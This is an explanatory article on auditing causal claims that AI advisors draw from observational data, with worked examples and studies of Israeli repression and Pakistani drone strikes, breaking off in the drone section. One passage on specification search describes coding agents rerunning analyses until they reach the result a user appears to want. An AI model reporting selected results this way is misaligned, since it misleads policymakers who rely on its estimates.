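# Auditing causal policy claims that AI advisors draw from observational data

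## What a causal policy claim needs, and why repression is a hard test

A causal policy claim is a claim that adopting a policy would change an outcome, usually by a stated amount, such as the claim that a curfew will cut attacks by a fifth or that a wage subsidy will raise employment by two points. Much of the evidence for such claims is observational, meaning it records what happened where nobody assigned the policy at random. In such data, a policy and an outcome can rise and fall together even though neither causes the other. Auditing a causal policy claim means checking whether the evidence justifies the causal wording, how uncertain the number is, and how that number came to be the one reported.

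Economists, statisticians and political scientists developed most of these checks long before AI systems could write policy memos. An AI advisor is an AI system that summarises research or analyses data for someone deciding on a policy. It can produce a fluent claim with a figure attached in minutes, and the reader may never open the underlying study, so the checks have become more pressing.

### What AI advisors do, and how many people use them

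Some of an AI advisor's work is summarising research. An official asks what researchers know about curfews and receives a page condensed from twenty studies. A small change of verb can seriously mislead the official, for example if a study reports that curfews "are associated with" fewer attacks and the summary says that they "reduce" them.

The other task is analysis, in which a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs its own code) takes a dataset and a question, chooses the variables, fits a statistical model and writes up the estimate. In Brookings' *The train has left the station*, a group of social scientists describe using one to produce, in under an hour, a twenty-page summary of how companies responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with statistical analyses and a complete replication file.

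The best recent figures on the use of AI for analysis come from Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Of these, 81% had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. That share was 39% among economists and 25% among political scientists. The most common use was writing code to analyse quantitative data, reported by 97% of coding-agent users and 77% of other AI users. Anthropic makes Claude Code, the most popular of these agents, and recruited respondents by offering access to its products, so the sample probably overrepresents enthusiasts. But use has probably grown since the survey, which took place only about two months after discussion of coding agents increased sharply.

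Evidence from inside government is patchier. In a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group, 27% said that AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025 (Axios, *AI use surges among policymakers*, 2026). In a survey of the British public sector, Global Government Forum's *GenAI on the rise*, more than half of respondents used generative AI and 41.9% had encountered errors it caused in their work. By contrast, *Generative artificial intelligence in policy analysis*, a survey and interview study of British think tanks, found that the technology played a "rather insignificant role" for analysts there. Avis (2026) tested AI tools on nineteen rapid evidence reviews for a British development and diplomacy programme and found them promising in the early stages of research but of limited use on complex questions. None of these sources counts how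 many causal claims AI systems write or how many of those claims are used in decisions.

AI-written material did reach a government in one case, documented in letters that Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released under freedom-of-information law. The department had hired the consultancy Deloitte to review whether the computer system behind its penalties for jobseekers worked as intended. In August 2025, weeks after Deloitte delivered its final report, a journalist passed on a welfare academic's discovery that the report cited works that did not exist. The department had agreed to the use of AI tools to analyse the system's code. Deloitte had also used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and it accepted that these uses had likely contributed to the errors. The department demanded back the last instalment of the fee,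 97,587 Australian dollars, and Fortune (2025) reported that Deloitte would pay a partial refund. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not change its findings or recommendations.

That report made no causal policy claim, and a non-existent book is one of the easiest errors to catch. A causal claim can be wrong even when every reference is genuine. One error described in the letters is closer to this problem. The journalist noted that the report gave a real article a false title and used it to justify design principles for the software, although the article criticised excessive conditions on welfare. Somebody had to read the article to notice this. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports, based on a freedom-of-information request, that individual members of staff are responsible for this checking at Britain's Ministry of Defence.

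### Deterrence, backlash and a worked example

Research on state repression and terrorism is a hard test for any advisor, human or artificial. Repression here means coercive state action against militants or the population around them, from arrests and curfews to bombing. There are two competing hypotheses about its effects.

Under the deterrence hypothesis, repression lowers violence by making it riskier and harder to carry out. Militants who expect prison or death have more reason not to fight, their neighbours have more reason to refuse them shelter, and a group that has lost its bomb-maker needs time to train another. Under the backlash hypothesis, repression raises violence because it angers people. People who had stayed out of the conflict join it after a raid on their street, and people who might have informed on militants stop talking to the police. Both hypotheses are plausible,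 and both could hold in the same conflict, since arrests might disrupt attacks this month but produce recruits for next year.

Suppose repression deters attacks in an invented country. It cuts monthly attacks from 10 to 8 when the threat is high, and from 2 to 1 when the threat is low. The government represses in 80 of 100 high-threat months and in 20 of 100 low-threat months.

| | Months with repression | Attacks per month | Months without repression | Attacks per month |
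|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threat | 80 | 8 | 20 | 10 |
| Low threat | 20 | 1 | 80 | 2 |
| All months | 100 | 6.6 | 100 | 3.6 |

An analyst who sees only the bottom row finds 6.6 attacks a month with repression and 3.6 without it. Repression appears to add three attacks a month, although it reduced attacks in every row above.

A causal effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened in the same months under a different policy. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, but we can compute it in an invented example. Without repression, the 100 repressed months would have averaged (80 × 10 + 20 × 2) / 100 = 8.4 attacks. They had 6.6, so repression prevented 1.8 attacks a month. The analyst mistakenly compared 6.6 with 3.6, the average of a much calmer set of months, instead of 8.4. This added 4.8 to the true effect of −1.8 and gave the misleading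 estimate of +3.0.

Even with the right comparison, there is more than one correct answer. Repression changed the number of attacks by −1.8 a month in the months when the government used it, and the effect would have been −1.2 in the months when it held back. The average over all 200 months is −1.5. Each figure is a different estimand, the exact quantity a study tries to measure, which specifies the effect, whom it applies to, where and over what period. A minister considering extending repression to the remaining months needs the −1.2 figure. The −1.8 figure is correct for the months when the government repressed, but it would overstate the reduction she could expect. Percentages can also mislead, because the same policy cuts attacks by 20% under high threat and by 50% under low threat.

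The threat level in the example is a confounder, something that influences both the policy and the outcome and so distorts their association. Confounding may also affect a result in Anthropic's survey, in which users of coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers than other researchers in the same discipline and at the same career stage. The survey report warns against reading this as an effect of the agents, because people who adopt a new tool early may already have been more productive. To test whether the agents have an effect, the researchers are running an experiment that gives some participants access at random.

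A related problem is reverse causation, in which the outcome, or the expectation of it, brings about the policy. If a government imposes curfews because its informants expect bombings, then in its records, curfews will come shortly before bombings. Knowing that the policy came first is therefore not enough to tell which caused the other.

### Identification and the four designs

Identification is the set of assumptions and the design that would let an analyst learn a causal effect from unlimited data. Estimation is the calculation of a number from the limited data at hand. The comparison in the bottom row of the table fails at identification, so ten thousand more months recorded in the same way would still give +3.0. To recover the true effect, the analyst needs to compare months with the same threat level. This gives −2 for high-threat months and −1 for low-threat months, or −1.5 on average.

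Regression with controls does this by fitting an equation such as

attacks = α + β × repression + γ × threat + error,

in which β is the estimated effect of repression among months with the same threat level. In the example β comes out at −1.5. The design identifies the effect only if the analyst has measured every important confounder, and measured it well.

The last condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose the analyst does not know the true threat level and relies instead on an official assessment that is right in four months out of five, whether or not the government uses repression. Months assessed as "high" threat average 7.6 attacks with repression and 6.0 without it. For "low" months, the averages are 4.5 and 2.5. The analyst could truthfully write in the memo that the estimate controls for threat, but repression would still appear to add about 1.8 attacks a month. Controlling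 for the assessment removes less than half of the error, and the estimated effect still has the wrong sign.

Because governments rarely publish what they knew when they acted, researchers use designs that depend less on measuring every confounder. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in places with the policy to the change in places without it. If attacks fall from 10 to 7 in districts under curfew and from 6 to 5 elsewhere, the estimated effect is −3 − (−1) = −2 attacks. This method removes permanent differences between districts, but it assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the curfew.

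An instrumental variable shifts the policy as if by chance and affects the outcome only through the policy. If courts assign detention cases to judges at random, and some judges approve detention more readily than others, the assignment can serve as an instrument. The exclusion restriction is the assumption that the assignment affects the outcome only through detention. It would fail if the stricter judges also gave longer sentences.

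Regression discontinuity uses a cutoff that decides who gets the policy. If an army imposes a curfew on every district with a threat score above 50, districts scoring 49 and 51 should be nearly alike in everything except the curfew. The comparison is unreliable if officers alter scores to move districts across the cutoff. Even a valid comparison measures only the effect near the cutoff, which may differ from the effect in the most violent districts.

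### What a standard error leaves out

An estimate usually comes with a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary if the same process produced new data. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate. Both are calculated as if the design and model were correct, so they measure only chance variation.

If attacks in the invented country scatter randomly around the averages in the table (as a Poisson process, the standard model for counts of independent events), the raw difference of +3.0 has a standard error of about 0.53 and a 95% interval from roughly 2.0 to 4.0. With ten times as many months, the interval narrows to between 2.7 and 3.3. The true average effect is −1.5, far outside both intervals, so the extra data makes the analyst more confident of a wrong answer.

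So the standard error does not account for confounding, reverse causation, errors in measuring threat or the possibility that the analyst tried several models. It can also understate the uncertainty due to chance, because the simple formula treats each month as independent. Threat tends to persist, so neighbouring months resemble one another, and 200 months may carry only as much information as a few dozen independent ones. An analyst who ignores this reports an interval that is too narrow.

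### The three questions of an audit

An auditor therefore checks whether the research design identifies the effect, whether the stated uncertainty is accurate, and whether somebody picked the reported result from many.

The most useful thing an auditor can learn about identification is why some places or months got the policy and others did not. Without an explanation in the memo, its causal wording has no basis. An explanation gives the auditor an assumption to examine, which takes knowledge of the setting as well as of statistics. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which reviews the British government's impact assessments, reported that its AI tools could check whether an assessment had followed the Treasury's official method but could not judge whether the assumptions in a cost-benefit analysis were defensible in the actual policy context. AI systems have improved a good deal since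 that December 2025 account, but checking the method and judging the assumptions remain separate tasks.

An honest statement of uncertainty should give an interval that allows for dependence between observations, and explain what the interval omits. A sensitivity analysis can supply part of that explanation by calculating how wrong an assumption must be before the conclusion changes. For example, it can calculate how strongly an unmeasured confounder would have to influence both repression and attacks to move a negative estimate to zero.

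The question about selection concerns results that the reader never sees. A specification is one set of choices about data, variables and statistical model, and a specification search means trying many and reporting those that suit a preferred conclusion. Suppose a policy has no effect and an analyst runs twenty independent tests, each with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Analyses of a single dataset overlap, so the real figure is usually lower, but an analyst who stops at the first agreeable result can still have a good chance of reporting noise as an effect. Researchers call this kind of search p-hacking, after the p-value used to judge significance.

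With a coding agent, each further attempt takes almost no effort, which matters most when the agent can tell from its instructions which answer the user wants. The problem can also arise across many researchers without any one of them being responsible. The Brookings commentary describes a scenario in which hundreds of researchers use agents to analyze one dataset, and calls the resulting false findings "collective p-hacking". Choices made before the statistical analysis can also shape the evidence. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Turobov and Coyle, 2026) applied four methods of machine-assisted reading to 63 United Nations texts and found no technical criterion for preferring one method over the others.

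A claim can do well on one of these questions and still fail another. The analyst in the invented country ran a single comparison, hid nothing, and computed the standard error correctly, but got the sign of the effect wrong.

### Why repression is so hard to study

Real governments, much like the invented one, repress when and where they expect violence. *Tortured Relations* (Hafner-Burton and Shapiro 2010) shows how badly this can undermine a careful study. The political scientists James Walsh and James Piazza had found fewer terrorist attacks in countries that respected "physical integrity" rights (freedom from murder, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment) and concluded that abusing those rights promotes terrorism. To establish which caused which, they had related attacks to a country's earlier human rights record.

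Hafner-Burton and Shapiro reran the model with the later human rights record in place of the earlier one. This is a placebo test, a check for an "effect" where none can exist, since next year's torture cannot cause this year's bombing. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals, so future respect for rights predicted current terrorism as well as past respect did. Abuse may still affect terrorism. Human rights records change slowly, so the later record partly repeats the earlier one, and the test could miss a real effect. But the causal claim rested on timing, and the test removes that reason for reading the correlation in one direction. The correlation held up well, and the findings on international terrorism barely changed when the model allowed for fixed differences between countries. Hafner-Burton and Shapiro accepted the correlation as a sound estimate of an association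 that revealed little about cause.

Knowing why a government changed its policy would help an auditor judge whether a before-and-after comparison is biased, but secrecy makes the reason hard to find. Hafner-Burton and Shapiro give three possible reasons for the rise in American drone strikes in Pakistan after Barack Obama took office: Pakistan's government may have found cooperation easier to defend at home, it may have felt more threatened, or Obama may have tolerated more civilian deaths than his predecessor did. If the threat had grown, a simple before-and-after comparison would make the strikes look worse than they were. The other two explanations do not obviously imply this bias. Studies of the campaign have since reached opposite conclusions about its effect.

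The outcome, like the motive, is hard to observe. An arrest that prevents a bombing looks the same in attack data as the arrest of someone who was planning nothing, because no attack is recorded in either case. Security agencies announce foiled plots, but outsiders can seldom check how advanced a plot was, and the agency has a stake in how advanced it appears. A lack of public evidence is occasionally informative. Hafner-Burton and Shapiro found few if any well-documented cases in which torture produced substantial intelligence, and they pointed out that its advocates had strong reason to declassify any such case because they faced serious legal jeopardy.

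The word "repression" covers acts with little in common. A night curfew, the detention of a suspect and the shelling of a village differ in whom they hurt and how precisely, so there is no reason to expect them all to have the same effect. Governments do not use them all together either. Hafner-Burton and Shapiro cite a statistical study by Piazza and Walsh in which terrorist attacks led to more government killings and disappearances but had no effect on torture, political imprisonment or freedom of speech, while another scholar concluded that attacks did lead to restrictions on speech. An AI summary that gives a single effect for "repression" has averaged over these differences or applied a finding about one act to the rest.

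In 2010, Hafner-Burton and Shapiro found no simple answer in the evidence on whether repressive American measures after September 11 had worked or backfired. They doubted that comparisons between countries alone could settle such questions. They recommended studying past decisions closely and looking for natural experiments, in which the level of repression changes for reasons unrelated to terrorism. Examples might include a surprise court ruling or the fall of an unusually liberal government over a financial scandal.

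They also suggested the periods when Britain eased its measures in Northern Ireland. In 1971 the British arrested large numbers of suspected members of the Irish Republican Army and held them without trial. According to Hafner-Burton and Shapiro, the arrests enraged the group's supporters and removed its moderate leaders, while more aggressive leaders escaped and stepped up the violence. This fits the backlash hypothesis closely. But the end of detention is a problematic natural experiment, because the Labour government ended it in the belief that it was increasing grievance and obstructing reconciliation, so this decision also depended on where the government thought the violence was heading.

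## Israel and the Palestinians: did repression follow attacks or cause them?

Suppose an AI advisor writes in a counterterrorism memo, "Repression in Israel increased terrorism." A hurried reader could draw that claim from *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, in which Dugan and Chenoweth (2012) related Israeli government actions to Palestinian attacks between 1987 and 2004. They wrote that repressive actions had "never led to decreases in terrorism" and had sometimes led to increases. To audit the claim, we need to know what they counted as repression and why Israel used more of it in some months than in others.

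Dugan and Chenoweth started from rational-choice theory, in which people turn to terrorism if they expect more from it than from abstaining. The expected value of an attack is

p × U(y − F) + (1 − p) × U(y),

where y is the benefit the attacker anticipates, F is the penalty, p is the chance of suffering it and U converts these outcomes into a measure of how much the attacker values them. Deterrence works by raising p or F. A government can also make it more attractive to abstain, for example by lifting a curfew or opening talks. Earlier research had mostly neglected this option, so the study measured conciliation as well as repression.

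### How news reports became a count of repression

The data on Israeli policy come from GATE-Israel, a database that Dugan and Chenoweth built from news reports. A program searched 243,448 Reuters articles for sentences in which an Israeli state body did something to a non-state group or population. The program got about 30% of cases wrong, and research assistants corrected these by hand. This left 6,070 actions between June 1987 and December 2004, over 90% of them directed at Palestinians.

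Each action received a score from 1 to 7, judged from the Palestinian point of view. Scores of 1 to 3 were conciliatory and ran from full concessions, such as signing a peace accord, through practical steps, such as releasing prisoners, to friendly statements. A score of 4 was neutral. The repressive scores were 5 for hostile words, 6 for physical coercion without apparent intent to kill (arrests, curfews, demolitions) and 7 for deadly force. Each action was also coded as discriminate if it was aimed at people suspected of involvement in terrorism, or indiscriminate if it directly affected people who were not suspected.

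"Repression" in this study is therefore broader than a reader of the memo would assume. An official's pessimistic comment and a missile strike each add one to the month's total. Blaming someone for an attack also counts, and that can only happen after an attack. The total also depends on what Reuters chose to report. Dugan and Chenoweth acknowledged that they could not entirely rule out that heavier reporting contributed to the rise in recorded actions over the years.

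They measured the outcome with the Global Terrorism Database, which lists 1,208 attacks on Israelis that they attributed to Palestinians. About 30% of the attacks had no known perpetrator, but they included these because most of the identified attackers were Palestinian. All data for 1993, the year of the Oslo peace accords, are missing because the company that first collected them lost the boxes.

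### What the monthly estimates show

The main model predicts the number of attacks in a month from Israel's actions in the month before and the number of attacks in each of the previous four months. It also adjusts for the years after 1997, for which researchers collected the attack data retrospectively. Dugan and Chenoweth fitted the model to all the months together and then separately to the First Intifada (the Palestinian uprising that began in December 1987), the calmer "Oslo Lull" from September 1993 and the much more violent Second Intifada from September 2000. The table gives the coefficients, with standard errors in brackets and an asterisk on estimates that differ from zero at the 5% level.

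| | Months | Mean attacks | Repressive actions | Conciliatory actions | Conciliatory actions squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All months | 191 | 5.84 | 0.009 (0.006) | 0.048 (0.031) | −0.003* (0.001) |
| First Intifada | 61 | 7.72 | −0.002 (0.014) | 0.280* (0.100) | −0.019* (0.008) |
| Oslo Lull | 76 | 3.07 | −0.011 (0.015) | 0.173* (0.064) | −0.007* (0.002) |
| Second Intifada | 52 | 7.79 | 0.021* (0.008) | −0.054* (0.023) | none |

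The model is a negative binomial regression, a standard choice for counts that vary a great deal. A coefficient of 0.021 means that each additional repressive action is associated with about 2% more expected attacks in the next month (a factor of e^0.021). Ten more actions are associated with 23% more attacks, with a 95% interval from roughly 5% to 44%.

That estimate comes only from the Second Intifada. Across all months, the coefficient is less than half as large and has a p-value of 0.15, and in the other two periods it is negative but close to zero. Dugan and Chenoweth published all of these results. An advisor that turned the result from 52 months into a general statement about Israel would be selecting among them.

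The results on conciliation are also easy to misreport. In the full sample, predicted attacks rise with the number of conciliatory actions up to eight a month and then fall. Dugan and Chenoweth describe this as more terrorism after eight or fewer actions and a drop after more than eight. But their rounded coefficients imply that predicted attacks stay above the level for a month with no conciliation until there are about sixteen actions. That threshold is about fifteen in the First Intifada, when the average month had four conciliatory actions, and about twenty-five in the Oslo Lull, when it had ten. So in most months of those two periods, the model predicts more attacks than if Israel had made no conciliatory move. The relationship is negative throughout only in the Second Intifada, with about 5% fewer attacks for each action. Dugan and Chenoweth themselves called the support from the two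 earlier periods qualified.

They also concluded that the backlash was "especially prominent" when Israel directed repression at Palestinians in general. But in the Second Intifada the coefficients for indiscriminate and discriminate repression are nearly identical, at 0.020 and 0.021. Only the first is statistically significant at the 5% level, because the second has a larger standard error (0.017 against 0.010). Israel took far fewer discriminate actions, which may explain the larger error. These two estimates are no evidence that one kind of repression provoked more attacks than the other.

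### Why a one-month lag does not settle the direction

Repression and attacks rose and fell together over the period, with a correlation of 0.49 between the quarterly counts. Some of this must reflect Israel responding to attacks. Dugan and Chenoweth therefore used Israel's actions from the previous month, which this month's attacks cannot have provoked, and controlled for four months of earlier attacks, which could have affected both Israeli policy and later violence. This is a reasonable safeguard against mistaking simple retaliation for an effect of repression. If Israel raids a town because of last month's bombings, and the same militants carry on bombing, the control for past attacks should remove much of the resulting correlation.

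Even among months with the same number of attacks, raids can appear to cause later attacks if the government acts on a forecast. Suppose several months each had six attacks. In half of them, informants warn the army of an offensive that would bring twelve attacks the next month. In the other half there is no warning, and six attacks would follow. The army carries out thirty raids after a warning and ten otherwise, and every ten raids prevent one attack. The next month then has 12 − 3 = 9 attacks after a warning and 6 − 1 = 5 without one.

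An analyst who compares the raids with the following month's attacks finds that twenty more raids go with four more attacks, or +0.2 per raid, when the true effect is −0.1. Lagging the policy does not remove this bias, because the raids did come first. Controlling for past attacks does not remove it either, because every month in the comparison had six. The warning is a confounder, like the threat level in the earlier invented country, and it does not appear in the record of past violence.

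Forecasts could affect the estimates for conciliation too. A government that expects calm may lift curfews and agree to talks, and the calm that follows will look like a result of its concessions. The Second Intifada results, with more attacks after repression and fewer after conciliation, may still be right, but forecasting alone could produce estimates with the same signs even if neither policy had the claimed effect.

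The control for past attacks also doesn't measure how deadly they were. In March 2002, according to a draft paper by Jaeger and Paserman (2005), Palestinians carried out eight suicide bombings inside Israel and more than 100 Israelis died. On 27 March a bomber killed 28 people at a Passover gathering in Netanya, and Israel responded with Operation Defensive Shield, a large offensive in the West Bank. A count of attacks gives the Netanya bombing the same weight as a shooting that injured nobody. If deadly attacks bring heavier repression and are also a sign that more attacks are coming, the monthly model will attribute some of those later attacks to the repression.

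Monthly totals also hide the order of events. *Not a Cycle of Violence* (Abrahams, Berman and colleagues, 2018) examined rocket fire and airstrikes in Gaza from 2007 to 2014 and found that when either side retaliated, it usually did so within a day or two. An attack, a reprisal and a counter-reprisal could therefore all fall in the same month. Suicide attacks from the West Bank during the Second Intifada may have taken weeks to plan, so a monthly interval suits those better, but no single lag suits every kind of response.

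Studies using the same database have found opposite effects of Israeli repression on later attacks. Hsu and McDowall (2020), in *Examining the state repression-terrorism nexus*, report that a 2015 reanalysis by Bejan and Parkin, which allowed attacks and government actions to influence each other, found that repression reduced later attacks and conciliation had no effect. Hsu and McDowall then combined features of both earlier studies, again allowing for influence in both directions, and found that repression increased attacks. The size of the increase varied with the scope of the repression and the type of target.

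A model that allows for influence in both directions improves on a single equation, but it still relies on what each side did in the past, so it cannot account for a secret warning. Of the three analyses of GATE-Israel, two find backlash and one finds deterrence. An auditor should not settle the matter by majority vote, because the disagreement shows that the sign of the estimated effect depends on modelling choices that the data alone do not determine.

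### What a Granger test can show

Much of the other research on this conflict asks who responds to whom, and its main tool is a test that the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969. To test whether repression "Granger-causes" attacks, an analyst first predicts today's attacks from attacks on previous days. She then adds repression on previous days:

attacks today = a + b₁ × attacks yesterday + … + c₁ × repression yesterday + … + error.

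The analyst tests jointly whether c₁, c₂ and the other coefficients on past repression are all zero, as they would be if repression added nothing to the prediction. If she can reject that hypothesis, repression Granger-causes attacks. She then swaps the two series to test the other direction. A vector autoregression (VAR) estimates both equations, in which each side's violence depends on its own past and on the other side's.

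A positive result means that past repression helps to predict future attacks even after accounting for past attacks. A minister cannot infer from this what would have happened with less repression. Jaeger and Paserman illustrate the difference between prediction and causation with share prices. Investors pay more for a share when they expect its dividends to rise, so prices help to predict dividends without causing them. Jaeger and Paserman also describe extremists who attack to block a ceasefire. If the ceasefire goes ahead anyway, the attacks will appear to have reduced the other side's violence.

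A negative result can mislead too. In the raids example, suppose the warned months were heading for eight attacks instead of twelve. Thirty raids would reduce eight to five, and ten raids would reduce six to five. The number of raids would not predict the next month's attacks, even though every raid still prevented a tenth of an attack, because the bias from forecasting would exactly cancel the deterrent effect.

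Dugan and Chenoweth reported in a note that Granger tests confirmed their findings, since government actions improved predictions of attacks in the cases where their estimates were significant and in no others. This supports their reading of the statistical pattern, but the tests use the same history of attacks and actions as the regressions, so they add no new information about why Israel acted when it did.

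### Did the Palestinians retaliate?

The best-known application of these tests to the conflict is *The Cycle of Violence?* (2008), in which the economists Jaeger and Paserman used daily deaths between September 2000 and January 2005. They measured each side's violence by the number of deaths on the other side. They found that Palestinian violence Granger-caused Israeli violence, but found no such link in the other direction. In the 2005 draft, the chance that at least one Palestinian would die was 7.2 percentage points higher on the day after a fatal Palestinian attack and 8.5 points higher on the fourth day. The estimates gave little sign that violence by either side directly deterred the other.

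The advisor would also have gone too far if it had relied on this study to claim that repression had no effect on terrorism. The published paper's estimate of the long-run response was 0.25 additional Israeli deaths for each Palestinian death, with a standard error of 0.15. The 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.54, so the data are consistent with no response, but also with about one additional Israeli death for every two Palestinian deaths.

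The outcome is also different from the one in GATE-Israel. The data on deaths omit curfews that kill nobody and attacks that the army foils. Jaeger and Paserman (2009) later used records of both attempted and completed violence to study suicide attacks and targeted killings. Their 2005 draft contained some evidence in favour of one coercive policy. Israelis died on fewer days after the army extended its presence in the West Bank in mid-2002, although the number of deaths did not fall.

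Jaeger and Paserman thought forecasting was unlikely to explain their results. They reasoned that if Israel had launched ineffective strikes ahead of attacks it expected, Israeli violence would have appeared to cause Palestinian violence, and they found no such pattern. This argument works for ineffective strikes, but effective ones could prevent enough attacks to hide the pattern, as in the example with five attacks in both groups. Jaeger and Paserman also pointed out that the number of deaths often depends on luck, such as whether a bomber boards a crowded bus. Neither side could have planned around such luck, so it strengthens their case more for the size of a day's death toll than for whether an attack took place at all.

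In 2010 Johannes Haushofer, Anat Biletzki and Nancy Kanwisher reached a different conclusion in *Both sides retaliate in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict*. They measured the Palestinian response by Qassam rocket attacks from Gaza as well as Israeli deaths. Most rockets kill nobody, so a study of deaths alone would miss this form of retaliation. They also allowed a different response time for each type of violence, including up to 22 days for rockets.

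Golan and Rosenblatt (2011), in *Revisiting the statistical analysis of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict*, disputed the statistics, partly because the series might be non-stationary, meaning that the typical level or variability of the violence changed over time. Two series that drift for separate reasons can seem related. Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher (2011), in *Reply to Golan et al*, answered that a standard test had supported stationarity and that they had included a separate adjustment for each year. They preferred calendar years to political events because choosing the events would have been arbitrary. Yearly adjustments can absorb slow changes, but they can miss changes that happen within weeks, such as those caused by a ceasefire or an offensive.

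*The Cycle of Violence in the Second Intifada*, by Asali, Abu-Qarn and Beenstock, reports that Golan and Rosenblatt also objected that the errors in such models are far from the bell-shaped normal distribution the tests assume. In the Jaeger and Paserman data, no Israelis died on 81% of days, and a few days had very many deaths. Asali and his co-authors reran Jaeger and Paserman's analysis and found that its conclusion depended on how the model was set up.

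With the original fourteen days of lags, their replication gave a p-value of 0.23 for a Palestinian response. With eight days, the best number by standard model-selection criteria, the p-value fell to 0.072. They counted this as evidence of retaliation, although it misses the usual 5% threshold. When they dropped the weakest lags and tested the rest, the response was clearly significant. A model designed for data with many zeros gave a p-value of 0.011 even with all fourteen days.

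The last of these results is the most persuasive, because it keeps the original lags and suits the data better. Dropping the weak lags is more questionable. It can reveal a real response that irrelevant lags would hide, but choosing the strong-looking lags and testing them on the same data tends to make the p-value too small. Asali and colleagues described every step, but this is still a mild form of specification search.

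They also used simulations to check the original test and found that, when there was no Palestinian response, it falsely reported one about 10.6% of the time instead of 5%. They suggested that this distortion explained why Jaeger and Paserman had found no response. But the distortion makes the test more likely to report a response, so it cannot by itself explain why the test missed one. If anything, it makes the p-value of 0.072 weaker evidence of a response. A separate simulation that added up the daily responses gave strong evidence of a small Palestinian reaction, about 0.09 Israeli deaths for each Palestinian death. The Israeli reaction was about 1.28 Palestinian deaths for each Israeli death.

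Asali and colleagues went further and called the relationship "genuinely causal". They argued that the errors left over from their equations were unrelated from one day to the next, so no omitted factor could be producing the link. An auditor should not accept this argument, because unrelated errors show that the model has captured the predictable pattern in the data, whatever produced it. Suppose intelligence about a planned bombing leads to a deadly raid on Monday, and the bombing happens anyway on Tuesday. The regression attributes the connection to Monday's deaths because the equation includes them but omits the intelligence. The estimate is then wrong, even though the leftover errors can still be unrelated from day to day.

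Abrahams and colleagues grouped attacks in the later Gaza violence into episodes separated by at least two days of calm. Militants started 91% of the 312 episodes, and in 58.7% only the militants attacked. After episodes with a retaliation and a counter-retaliation, the median period without attacks was 3.1 days, compared with 3.4 days for all episodes, so Israeli reprisals seemed neither to deter violence nor to prolong it. This comparison is open to doubt for the same reason as the others. Israel tended to hold back until militants had launched several attacks, so the episodes it answered may have been the ones most likely to lead to more violence.

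The same paper misdescribes a study by Dugan and Chenoweth. Its summary describes an analysis of daily data which found that Israel's actions were apparently unprovoked. Dugan and Chenoweth used monthly data, and their published models predict only Palestinian attacks, so the models do not estimate what provoked Israel. An AI advisor that relied on this summary instead of the study would repeat the errors.

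### House demolitions and the average effect

The term "repression" may also cover policies with opposite effects. Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor studied Israel's demolition of Palestinian houses during the Second Intifada. According to Dugan and Chenoweth's summary of the study, demolishing the homes of suicide attackers' families reduced later suicide attacks, while precautionary demolitions, which did not punish a particular attack, sharply increased them.

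A plausible explanation for the difference is that someone considering a suicide attack has no punishment of his own to fear but may care what happens to his parents' house. A precautionary demolition gives him no such reason to hold back, because his family loses its home whatever he does. The demolition may also anger the whole neighbourhood.

GATE-Israel classifies both kinds of demolition as physical coercion and counts each as one repressive action. If their effects have opposite signs, the average effect could be positive one year and negative the next just because Israel carried out a different mix of demolitions.

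The estimates for the two policies are probably also biased differently. A punitive demolition follows an attack that has already happened, whereas the army may carry out a precautionary one where it expects trouble. Part of the increase after precautionary demolitions could therefore reflect trouble the army already expected rather than an effect of the demolitions.

The advisor's sentence needs a time period, a definition of repression and a weaker verb. The strongest version the evidence supports is: "During the Second Intifada, each additional hostile or coercive Israeli action that Reuters reported was associated with about 2% more Palestinian attacks the following month, after adjustment for recent attacks. But researchers using the same database disagree on whether repression raised or lowered the number of attacks."

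## Drone strikes in Pakistan: one campaign, opposite estimates

Between 2006 and 2016 the United States carried out 420 drone strikes in Pakistan. All but two hit the Federally Administered Tribal Areas (FATA), a region on the Afghan border where al-Qaida, the Pakistani Taliban and other armed groups had bases. If asked whether the strikes reduced terrorism, an AI advisor could find a published study to support either answer. *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (Johnston and Sarbahi, 2016) reports that strikes were associated with fewer and less deadly attacks. *Gone with the wind* (Mahmood and Jetter, 2023) concludes that strikes caused up to 19% of all terrorist attacks in the country and more than 3,000 deaths. Its earlier working paper, *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes* (Mahmood and Jetter, 2019), put the share of attacks at 16%.

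The table compares the two designs, with standard errors in brackets. The 2023 estimate comes from *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"*, in which Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues reran the study for the Institute for Replication, a network that checks published social science.

| | Johnston and Sarbahi | Mahmood and Jetter |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One of FATA's seven agencies (districts) in one week | All of Pakistan on one day |
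| Period | January 2007 to September 2011 | January 2006 to December 2016 |
| Outcome | Attacks, chiefly on civilians, relative to population | All terrorist attacks, as a daily average |
| Time window | The week of the strike | The seven days after the strike |
| Controls | Permanent differences between agencies; anything common to all agencies in a given week | Recent attacks, Pakistani military action, day of the week, month, Ramadan, a steady trend; in 2023 also temperature and rain |
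| Estimate per strike | −0.049 (0.012) | +4.38 (1.60) in 2019; +2.93 (1.02) in 2023 |

### Fewer attacks in the week of a strike

Johnston and Sarbahi fitted the equation

attacks = agency effect + week effect + β × strikes + error.

The agency effect absorbs lasting differences between agencies, such as terrain, and the week effect absorbs anything that affected all seven agencies at once, such as heavy snow or a religious festival. The estimate of β was −0.049 for attacks and −0.241 for the number of people killed or wounded.

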